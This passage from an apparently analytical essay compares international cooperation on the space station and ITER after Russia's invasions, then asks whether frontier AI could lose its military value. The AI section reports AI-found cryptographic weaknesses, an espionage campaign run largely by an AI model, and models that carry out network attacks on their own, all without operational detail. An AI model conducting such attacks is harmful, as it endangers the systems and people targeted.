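The cases support the weaker claim that countries cooperate more readily on a technology as its military value fades. The best evidence comes from the two kinds of fusion and from Reykjavik, where the same governments treated a harmless technology and a dangerous one very differently. But fading military value isn't enough on its own. The Super Collider had none and still didn't become an international project, and China remained outside the station.

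None of the cases in the table refutes the strong form of the claim, that rivals can pool work only after a technology has stopped being decisive. But only the Baruch Plan, inertial fusion and missile defense really test it, and each had other problems that might have prevented cooperation anyway. Apollo–Soyuz suggests that the strong form should be about what a partner can learn rather than the technology as a whole, since the two sides flew together without sharing their rocket technology.

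A different choice of cases might have given the strong form less support. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, German and Soviet officers secretly trained pilots, tried out tanks and tested poison gas together at bases in Russia. Aircraft, tanks and gas were among the most important weapons of the day, and the two countries were at war by 1941. Whether this refutes the strong form depends on how likely each thought the other was to attack in 1930, when both were probably more worried about Poland and its allies. Hindsight makes it tempting to score that rivalry as high, and it affects every row of the table in the same way.

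The sample has other weaknesses. The United States is a partner in all eleven cases, and the Soviet Union or Russia in most of them, so they may reveal more about those two countries than about rivals in general. Famous successes and failures are also easier to find than proposals that officials quietly dropped. If each of the four factors is rated high or low, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover about seven. The best test of the strong form would be one of the missing combinations, in which two rivals want a decisive technology that neither can afford alone. The superpowers could always afford their most important weapons, so these cases can't show what rivals would do if they couldn't.

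## What renewed rivalry did to the two projects

If the decisiveness hypothesis is right, a joint project should survive renewed rivalry (r) as long as its military decisiveness (D) stays low. Neither project has lost a member, even though relations between Russia and the West have collapsed since 2014 and American and European officials now describe fusion as a race.

### The station after Crimea

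Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. In early April NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the space station. NASA had retired its shuttles in 2011, and only the Russian Soyuz could carry crews to the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of Russia's space industry, whom the United States had put under sanctions, joked that American astronauts could get there by trampoline.

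In May Rogozin announced that Russia would not keep the station going past 2020, although Washington wanted it to. He also said Russia would stop selling RD-180 rocket engines for launches of American military satellites. Russia carried out neither threat. Roscosmos agreed early in 2015 to stay until 2024, and the Russian engine maker kept delivering RD-180s until 2021.

Washington responded mainly by reducing its dependence on Russia. Congress restricted the use of Russian engines for military launches, and NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop crew capsules under a program it had begun before Russia annexed Crimea. By the time SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020, NASA had spent nearly $4 billion on about 70 Soyuz seats.

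### Ukraine and the threats to leave

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden said that new American export controls would degrade Russia's space program. Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. The next month he ended sales of rocket engines to the United States.

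Work aboard the station went on much as before. The American astronaut Mark Vande Hei came home in a Soyuz on 30 March, as planned. In July three cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist republics in Ukraine, and NASA responded with a very rare public rebuke of Russia.

That month President Vladimir Putin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, who told Putin on 26 July that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". The phrase left the year of departure open. Russia never gave formal notice under the treaty, and in April 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. Borisov was threatening to give up Russia's only station several years before it could have another. Propulsion and power were still divided between Russia and the United States, so neither could easily run the station alone.

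### Exchanging seats

On 15 July 2022, the day Rogozin lost his job, NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to carry some of each other's crew members without payment. Frank Rubio flew on a Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina became the first cosmonaut to fly on a Dragon in October.

The exchange guards against the grounding of either spacecraft. If only Americans flew on Dragon and only Russians on Soyuz, a long grounding of one type could leave half the station without anyone trained to run it. The risk became real in December 2022, when Rubio's Soyuz lost its coolant while docked and engineers moved his seat liner into a Dragon in case the crew had to evacuate. An empty replacement Soyuz docked in February 2023, but it was meant for the next crew, so Rubio stayed until September, for a total of 371 days.

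While the two governments were cutting most other ties, their space agencies made themselves more dependent on each other. This was fairly safe because a passenger learns how to live and work in a capsule but not how to manufacture one, so leakage (t) was low.

### From 2028 to 2030, and perhaps 2032

Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, said in August 2025 that the partners would run the station until 2028 and then begin bringing it down. The July 2026 agreement added two years. Bakanov announced it hours after a Soyuz delivered Kikina, another cosmonaut and an American to the station, according to The Moscow Times. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had come to Baikonur to watch the launch and met Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, there. Manturov's office said the two countries had worked out a joint program for ending flights in late 2030.

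The station's age may end the partnership before politics does. Air has leaked for years from a small compartment at the end of the Zvezda module, and the leaks have recently strained relations between the agencies.

In October, Manturov told the upper house of Russia's parliament that Moscow was discussing with its partners whether to keep operating the International Space Station until 2032. He said this would not change the plan to start deploying a separate Russian station in 2028, according to *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Russian space plans usually slip, so extending the shared station also protects Russia against being left without one if its own is late.

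### Why Russia is still in ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union excluded Russia from its main research programs. CERN ended Russia's observer status and let its cooperation agreement with the country lapse in 2024. But Russia remained a full member of ITER, even though the project is on EU territory. ITER's members may leave but have no power to expel one another, according to the Swedish news article *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026).

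Russia has also kept delivering parts for ITER. In November 2022, the ninth month of the war, it shipped a 200-tonne magnet coil from St. Petersburg to France. It also supplies switchgear, conductors and large resistors that protect the superconducting magnets, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that the project was impossible without Russia, according to *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) in the Russian online newspaper Век. If the expected Russian deliveries failed to arrive, he said, "we will get stuck, we will stop". He said nobody else supplied what Russia did, listing parts of the wall facing the plasma, gyrotrons for heating, and measuring instruments.

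Bécoulet was speaking at a congress in St. Petersburg that the Russian government helped organize, and he probably overstated the point. Japan also makes gyrotrons for ITER, and China makes panels for the inner wall. Other members could presumably replace many Russian parts, but doing so would take years, and they would have to agree on who would pay.

### The dispute in Brussels

In May 2025 three center-right members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission how it planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. According to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, a page by the activist group Leave Russia, they pointed out that the Commission's plan to stop depending on Russian energy "is silent on fusion energy". One of the three, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), wrote in *Russia’s involvement in ITER* that Russian membership was deeply problematic, but accepted that excluding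 one party would in practice endanger the whole project.

The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that July that only Moscow could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised", according to a summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*. Later events are hard to reconcile with that answer. In June 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute on research, training and information exchange, and in July it hosted Russia's science minister and a large delegation. The institute's head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said in December that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to another Sputnik report, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026).

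Critics object to Russia's involvement on both moral and practical grounds. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), from a Ukrainian outlet, argues that a state which systematically violates international law should not take part without at least an open political debate, and cites CERN's decision as proof that Europe can make hard choices. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reports that the EU's auditors suggested Russian involvement would cause delays and extra costs, and that ITER disputed this. The European Parliament has asked for strict enforcement of sanctions when European suppliers buy components for ITER.

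ITER is also less of an exception than it first appears. Mukhina (2026), in *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*, reports on a German environmental group suing to keep Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, out of a fuel plant at Lingen. EU countries bought €348 million of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025, and Rosatom has about 44 percent of the world's capacity to enrich uranium. Fission fuel is not a pooled research project, but Europe has treated it the same way as ITER, mostly cutting Russia off where it could manage without Russia.

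### Seven modules out of nine

Construction of the reactor has had its best two years so far. In April 2025 workers resumed lowering modules into the pit, each made up of a vessel sector with its shields and coils. ITER (2026) announced that the sixth module went in on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. Engineers also finished repairing the cracked cooling pipes in the thermal shields that summer, according to ITER's *Tokamak assembly* (2026).

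The seventh module followed on 25 and 26 November. Crews had to fit it between two modules already in place, with about five centimeters to spare on each side. 罗 (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, reported for China's Xinhua news agency that ITER expects to place the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027. Workers will then weld the nine sectors into a closed ring, which is harder than lifting them. The earlier trouble with the sectors' edges was at these joints.

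The dates for operation haven't moved. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) confirms that ITER plans to begin research operation in 2034 and to run on deuterium alone in 2035. Deuterium–tritium operation is to start in 2039 and proceed in two stages. ITER aims first to reach a Q of 10 while limiting the total neutron dose, and then to run longer pulses. The six months gained in assembly are useful but small compared with the thirteen years that remain.

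Russia, China and the United States all sent senior representatives to the ITER Council in June 2026. A Chinese-led industrial consortium does much of the assembly (ITER, 2025). Chinese companies are thus gaining the kind of practical experience that Richard Perle feared the Soviet Union would get, and the other members are paying most of the cost.

### Fusion as a race

Some American politicians and companies now argue that fusion is too valuable to leave to a rival. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has a commission on fusion whose leaders include a senator from each party. In late 2025 the commission estimated that China had mobilized at least $6.5 billion, and perhaps $13 billion, for fusion infrastructure since 2023. It thought the United States still led in science and private investment but might lose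 the industry, as it had lost solar panels and batteries. It asked for $10 billion in public money, an executive order making fusion a national security priority, and a start on more than one demonstration plant by the end of 2028.

The members of this commission had a lot to gain from its advice. They included the chief executives of two leading fusion companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion, and the directors of two national laboratories. The estimate of Chinese spending came from SCSP itself and covered several approaches to fusion, not only tokamaks. But China's effort is clearly large. In July 2025 state-owned companies set up the China Fusion Energy Company with registered capital of 15 billion yuan, about $2.1 billion. A research institute in Hefei is building BEST, a tokamak much smaller than ITER that is meant to burn deuterium and tritium. Its builders hoped to finish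 it in 2027, more than a decade before ITER is due to use that fuel.

Europeans have adopted the same language. Visiting the site in September 2026, Jørgensen called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said he wanted the EU to be the first to commercialize it, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Europe owns the reactor jointly with its competitors, but the director of ITER's European agency spoke of "the fusion race" when describing Europe's delivery of the last vessel sector, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports.

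This probably means that D has risen a little, because the definition includes bargaining, and a country that controlled the supply of fusion plants might be able to put pressure on its customers. But a power plant that a rival builds first doesn't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate, and other countries can copy it or buy gas in the meantime. The race is mainly over an industry and its profits. If governments start to treat fusion as a security matter anyway, they may restrict cooperation as they would for a weapon.

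### Old designs in the joint machine

ITER's magnets use superconductors that work only at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Since the members approved its design in 2001, manufacturers have learned to make long tapes of newer superconductors that tolerate much stronger fields. The difference matters because fusion power per cubic meter rises with the square of the plasma's pressure, and the pressure that magnets can hold rises with the square of the field B:

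power per cubic meter ∝ (pressure)² ∝ B⁴

SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is designed for a field of 12.2 tesla at the center of its plasma, against ITER's 5.3. All else equal, fusion power per cubic meter rises with the fourth power of the field, which would give SPARC about 28 times ITER's. Its designers expect only about 12 times as much because they plan to run the plasma further below its pressure limit. SPARC could therefore produce 140 megawatts, with a Q similar to ITER's, from a plasma with one fortieth the volume, though no machine has yet shown this.

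So the newest tokamak technology is going into machines outside ITER. The pattern in spending is more uneven. In the table, China's share of ITER is 9.1 percent of the European Parliament's figure for the total cost, €25.8 billion, and China's other spending is SCSP's estimate.

| Member | Public money for ITER | Public money for other fusion work |
|---|---|---|
| China | About €2.3 billion over the whole of construction | $6.5–13 billion since 2023 |
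| United States | $240 million in fiscal 2024 | $550 million in fiscal 2024 |
| European Union | €5.6 billion for 2021–2027 | About €0.6 billion for 2021–2025 |

The figures cover different periods and categories, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. China seems to have committed more than twice as much to domestic fusion in a few years as its entire share of ITER is worth. American fusion money also goes mostly to projects other than ITER, especially when private investment is included. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, put private and related investment worldwide at nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, most of it in American companies. The EU budget allots far more to ITER than to other fusion work, though national governments add their own money, and Germany alone has promised more than €1 billion over five years.

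None of this shows that governments are keeping their best work from ITER. Any machine that takes decades to build will contain old technology, even with a single owner, and the better superconductors weren't available in quantity when the members settled the design. Engineers have made changes where they still could, such as replacing beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall. ITER is also passing its know-how to private fusion companies, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the agreement doesn't oblige members to share what they develop independently, so even if nobody wants it to, the joint machine will fall further behind.

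### Three explanations for survival

The inequality used earlier described a decision to join. A decision to stay needs one more term, X, for what a state would lose by leaving:

S + N + X > r × t × D

In the earlier example, raising r to 0.9 with D at 200 increased the expected loss to 36, against a benefit of 10, so the partners should have left. If X is 30, the left side becomes 40 and they stay. A project can therefore survive a high D if the partners would lose enough by leaving.

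Low military stakes would explain survival by keeping the right-hand side small. The other two explanations concern X. The first is sunk hardware, a machine that already exists and can't be divided among the partners. The money spent on it is gone either way, but a government that leaves also gives up what the machine could still do. The second is mutual dependence, where each side needs the other's continuing work to keep the machine running or finish it.

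Europe and the United States had several other joint projects or contracts with Russia in 2022, and their fates help to separate the explanations.

| Project or contract | Hardware in place | Could the West go on without Russia? | Military stakes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | In orbit, with a crew | Not soon | Low | Continued |
| ITER | Partly built | Only with long delays | Low | Continued |
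| CERN | Built and running | Yes | None | CERN ended most cooperation |
| ExoMars | European rover built | Only with long delays | Low | Europe ended cooperation |
| RD-180 engines | Delivered | Yes, after the last delivery in 2021 | High | Russia ended sales |

ExoMars is the most informative of these cases. The European Space Agency had a finished Mars rover due to fly in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. It gave up the partnership within months of the invasion, which delayed the rover by at least six years. So neither finished hardware nor low stakes is enough to save a joint project, and CERN is further evidence that low stakes are not enough.

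Dependence explains more, but the size of the loss matters too. ExoMars also depended on Russia, but ending that cooperation postponed one experiment. Ending cooperation on the station might have meant losing a laboratory with people aboard, and ending it on ITER might have left Europe with an unfinished reactor after spending billions of euros. ITER's members also had no legal way to expel Russia, whereas CERN only had to let an agreement expire.

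Dependence on a rival seems able to outweigh even high military stakes for a while. From 2014 to 2021 the United States kept buying Russian engines that launched some of its spy satellites, although Congress disliked it. Rogozin cut off sales only when the Americans had all the engines they needed, so the threat no longer gave Russia much leverage. But the engines were finished goods, and selling them transferred little know-how, so this case can't show that rivals would keep developing a decisive technology together.

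### What each explanation predicts for a successor

A new project starts with X at zero, since nobody has anything to lose by staying out. If sunk hardware held the partners together, they should keep the old machine running for as long as it is safe and then build any successors separately. If mutual dependence held them together, they should do the same, but each side should also spend money to need the other less. If low military stakes made the partnership possible, even hostile governments could build a joint successor, provided that sharing the cost saved enough.

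The station's recent history best fits the view that dependence kept the partners together. NASA now has its own crew capsules, and since 2022 it has also used American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit. In 2024 it hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down, a job it had once expected Russian cargo ships to do. NASA has also paid several companies to design commercial stations to replace it, while Russia is preparing modules of its own. Each extension of the station's life has given both sides more time to prepare to do without the other.

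NASA and Roscosmos once considered a successor to the ISS. In September 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, they signed a statement of common interest in a small station near the Moon. Rogozin later complained that the American plan gave Russia too minor a role, and in March 2021, almost a year before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia agreed to plan a lunar research station with China instead. Russia had accepted a junior role in 1993, when it could hardly afford a station alone, but by 2021 it had the option of working with China.

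Neither government has announced plans for a joint successor to the ISS. The July 2026 talks covered only shared technical standards for separate future stations. Common docking ports would let one country's spacecraft rescue another's crew, much as American and Soviet engineers intended in 1975. They would also reveal very little about how either side builds its stations.

No joint US–Russian successor to ITER is in prospect either, but this is weaker evidence of the effect of rivalry. China, Europe, Japan and South Korea were planning their own demonstration power plants long before relations broke down, because each wanted an industry that could sell reactors. ITER's members agreed to share an experiment, and even those on good terms expected to compete once it worked.

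## Whether frontier AI could lose its military decisiveness

Frontier AI is gaining military value, whereas fusion reactors and crewed space stations had lost most of theirs before rivals pooled work on them. The United States and China build most of the leading models, and by December 2026 Washington was restricting both China's access to the chips that train such models and some of the research that American companies do with them. Under the decisiveness hypothesis, the two countries could pool work on AI only if it began to lose military value.

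### What AI is worth to spies and soldiers

Outsiders can't measure military decisiveness (D) directly, but secrecy is a good sign of it. The best-documented secrecy about AI concerns code-breaking. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and many government communications by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers at the American company Anthropic used one of its general-purpose models to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

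Later findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected. They hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 3 December the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in The Jerusalem Post, quoted Reuters' sources as saying that Google had stopped too, and that the NSA was considering rules to require security clearances for such research and give the agency a first look at significant findings.

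In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the government and restricted access to the details. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The companies did not mention a pause, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had agreed to one. Several news organizations have reported the pause, but their reports rely on anonymous sources. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large technology companies and independent experts object that controls on research would harm American security.

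The NSA is trying to close a field in which a company was publishing a few months earlier, which is roughly the reverse of the opening of magnetic fusion in 1958.

AI models have also become good at hacking. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that ran almost entirely on its own model, and attributed it to a group working for the Chinese state. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. It also cited reports that suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government, so it has a financial interest in raising alarm. But more than 100 other companies warned the same month that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks,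 according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Spying and hacking are valuable, but neither gives a nuclear power what would matter most under Powell's argument, the ability to attack another nuclear power without fear of retaliation. Some analysts worry that future AI could provide it by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defense that nothing gets through. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review these fears and the doubts about them in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. So D today probably comes partly from espionage and partly from what governments expect of later models. Those expectations may differ widely between governments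 because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count missiles.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau released a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a data center to get a license to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American buyers are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*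 (2026).

The Missile Technology Control Regime of the 1990s covered goods and know-how that crossed a border. The new rule also covers the use of a machine that stays in Malaysia. It targets general-purpose chips, which can train a chatbot as easily as a hacking tool, so officials evidently consider general AI ability itself worth denying to a rival.

The United States starts with a large advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

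### How AI differs from a tokamak or a station module

The differences between AI and the two historical technologies are real, but each has exceptions.

Most important, the same model can serve civil and military ends. Nobody trained Anthropic's model specially to attack HAWK, and it could also write a company's billing software. A tokamak can't do anything comparable. The space station is a closer match, since its modules descend from a military station and its rockets from missiles. Some AI systems do only one task. A model that predicts the weather or protein shapes can't plan a battle, though it may have other military uses.

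A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be copied in hours. Anyone who steals them has the whole model and can copy it indefinitely, whereas the United States owned the module Zarya but couldn't have built a second one. Stolen weights resemble the finished rocket engines that Russia delivered to India without the manufacturing technology, because the thief gets a working product but not the data, methods and experience needed to train its successor. Unlike the engines, however, a stolen model can help develop the next one. Running many copies takes a lot of chips, so copying is less useful to a country that has few.

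Private firms own most frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs, and Hatz found that critics of the nuclear analogy often cite this difference. Yet Boeing and Khrunichev were also companies, and private firms are now building some of the most advanced tokamaks. Governments also have some control over the AI companies. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

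AI also advances in a matter of months. ITER's members expect to take 33 years from signing their agreement to running the reactor on its full fuel. At their present pace, AI developers would release dozens of generations of models in that time. Weapons have sometimes developed quickly too, and the first atomic bomb came only seven years after the discovery of fission. AI is moving faster still, so an assessment of D may be out of date before diplomats finish debating it.

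### If AI disappoints in war

Magnetic fusion lost its military importance because its expected military uses turned out to matter little. Frontier AI could lose its importance too if its capabilities level off, or if they keep growing but don't prove decisive in war.

Cost is one reason to expect a slowdown. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the yearly additions by about 100 (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), and investors may not pay for that. If progress depends mainly on more chips, it would slow when investment slowed.

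Another argument is that models will improve but societies will absorb them slowly. Factory owners who first adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that its effects were broad but gradual, and that they favored countries with a strong civil electrical industry. On this view, being first to invent something matters less than training enough people to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", also expect institutions to limit the speed of change. Armies are slow to change because new equipment has to pass through procurement and production, and officers have to learn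 to fight with it.

Some evidence supports this view even at the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and none could reliably meet its standards. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and worst on work that required judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. War also requires a great deal of judgment, with poor information.

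But there is no sign yet of capabilities leveling off. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, up from a best score of 169 a month earlier. The new score was higher than the trend before September predicted. The comparison with electricity also works better for some military tasks than for others. An army has to rebuild itself to get the full benefit of AI in battle, but an intelligence agency that becomes able to read its rival's messages gets most of the benefit at once. Hacking and code-breaking are entirely digital, and AI has improved fastest at them.

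So the argument from slow adoption seems strong for tanks and logistics and weak for espionage. It would be stronger if general scores stayed flat for a year or two while spending on chips kept rising, or if armies with the best models fought no better than armies without them. But even if progress stopped tomorrow, AI would keep the abilities it already has, such as finding flaws in software.

### If narrower systems take over

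Crewed stations lost their military role to specialized satellites that needed no crew. General-purpose models might likewise lose theirs to specialized models. A drone needs a small, fast model that can recognize a target while the enemy is jamming its radio link, but it doesn't need general abilities. A commander would probably also prefer a system that engineers can test thoroughly, which is easier if it does only one thing. If most weapons came to rely on such systems, a government might share its general models and keep only the specialized ones secret.

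Booz Allen gives this idea some support, arguing that cyberattack risk depends on the whole system, including the model's software tools and how freely it can act. A weaker model with good tools may therefore do the job of a stronger one.

But somebody has to build the narrow systems, and general models are increasingly good at building things. If the best general model can design a better drone controller or a faster code-breaking program, then D hasn't fallen, because the model still provides a military advantage through the systems it designs, even if it is never used on the battlefield. No satellite ever depended on a crewed station for its design, so the precedent is weak on this point, which matters most.

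As of December 2026, the NSA and export officials are doing nearly the opposite of what they would do if specialized systems were taking over. In that case, the NSA would be losing interest in unreleased general models, and export officials would be relaxing the rules on general-purpose chips while tightening those on particular weapon parts.

### If both sides have enough

Nuclear weapons reached saturation when each superpower could destroy the other and a bigger bomb added little. For AI, saturation would mean that the second-best country's models were good enough for every important military task, so the leader gained little from being ahead.

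The best evidence that frontier AI could lose its military decisiveness is how quickly others catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a convenient comparison because the strongest come from China, while the strongest closed models come from the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

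Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models were on average four months behind closed models in general ability. They are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the largest estimate of that gap, and two estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are slightly lower. The first, in July, compared China's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. The second, in December, was *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found that Kimi did about as well on three simulated networks as the Anthropic model, which dates from June.

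| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, from June to November |

These gaps are small given that the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China. Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders, perhaps because they know what is possible and can learn from published work. Spying may also help. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas would leak from even a very secure AI project and leave rivals close behind.

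Code-breaking could also saturate because defenders can replace a weak algorithm, and once everyone has done so the attack is useless. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the internet was already moving to new algorithms. Unless AI defeats all of the hard math problems that encryption relies on, its attacks will show which ones deserve trust. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. New algorithms won't protect messages that an intelligence agency has already recorded and can decrypt later, but those messages lose value over time.

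Raschka acknowledges that the estimates compare only public models, and that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A short delay can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it probably led the open-weight models when it came out.

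A constant delay could even become a growing lead. If a leader's ability doubles every *d* months and its rival is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a delay of three months, the factor is 1.2 if ability doubles every year, 2 if it doubles every three months, and 8 if it doubles every month. Ability has no natural unit, so these numbers only illustrate the argument, but people who expect different growth rates can disagree about whether the same three-month gap matters.

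Those who expect a lasting lead think that *d* will shrink. AI already does part of the work of improving AI. If it did nearly all of that work, each generation could produce a better one sooner, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. The country that reached this point first might pull so far ahead that its rival never recovered, and some writers think it could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing to build such systems but still take this possibility seriously. They also report the main reasons for doubt, including countermeasures, espionage and the time it takes to turn ideas into equipment.

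Neither side has decisive evidence. No company or country has so far kept a long lead in public models, which favors a gradual spread. But people still directed most AI research during that period, and the argument for a lasting lead is about what happens once they no longer do. The November chip rule should provide a partial test. If Chinese models stay three to six months behind through 2027 despite having less access to foreign chips, that would be good evidence that followers can keep up. A steadily growing gap would support the argument for a lasting lead.

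Even real parity might not be safe. Nuclear saturation gave two powers a shared reason to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, but AI developers who publish their weights make their models available to anyone. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which close competitors are especially dangerous, since each has a reason to deploy systems before they are safe.

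At saturation, security officials in one country wouldn't much care when a stronger model came out in the other, and successful attacks would stop increasing with each generation of models. In late 2026, attacks were still increasing. After a wave of serious software flaws that October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the number of flaws being found was rising exponentially. He expected it to level off, but only after a long time.

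### If civil AI separates from military AI

Reactors for power stations no longer resemble those for submarines, so countries can trade power reactors while keeping submarine reactors secret. AI developers have taken some steps toward a similar separation. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Companies could one day sell a harmless civil model worldwide while a military version runs only on classified computers.

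For now, though, this is low leakage (t) rather than low D. OpenAI gives ordinary users and trusted testers the same basic technology but sets rules for which abilities each group may use. As AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it.

Developers could probably keep some knowledge out of a model. If they left pathogen research out of the training data, for instance, the model would be less able to help make biological weapons. Hacking is much harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program takes nearly the same skill as writing a good one. Code-breaking and mathematics overlap in the same way. A civil model without these skills would be worth far less to the companies paying for it, so its owners would have little reason to build it.

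A demanding test would be to give military engineers the weights of a top civil model and see whether they could turn it into a weapon for much less than it would cost to train one from scratch. If they repeatedly failed, civil and military AI would have become separate technologies, and officials might license the civil weights for export as they do power reactors. No frontier model has publicly passed such a test.

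### If the rivalry ends

Better relations between Washington and Beijing would lower rivalry (r) without changing D. The space station shows how much this can matter, since Washington dropped its objection to docking with Mir within months of the Soviet collapse. A similar change in US-China relations might allow cooperation on AI that no technical development would.

Frontier AI doesn't look close to losing its military decisiveness. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, part of the American fear may be misplaced, and better information could lower r somewhat.

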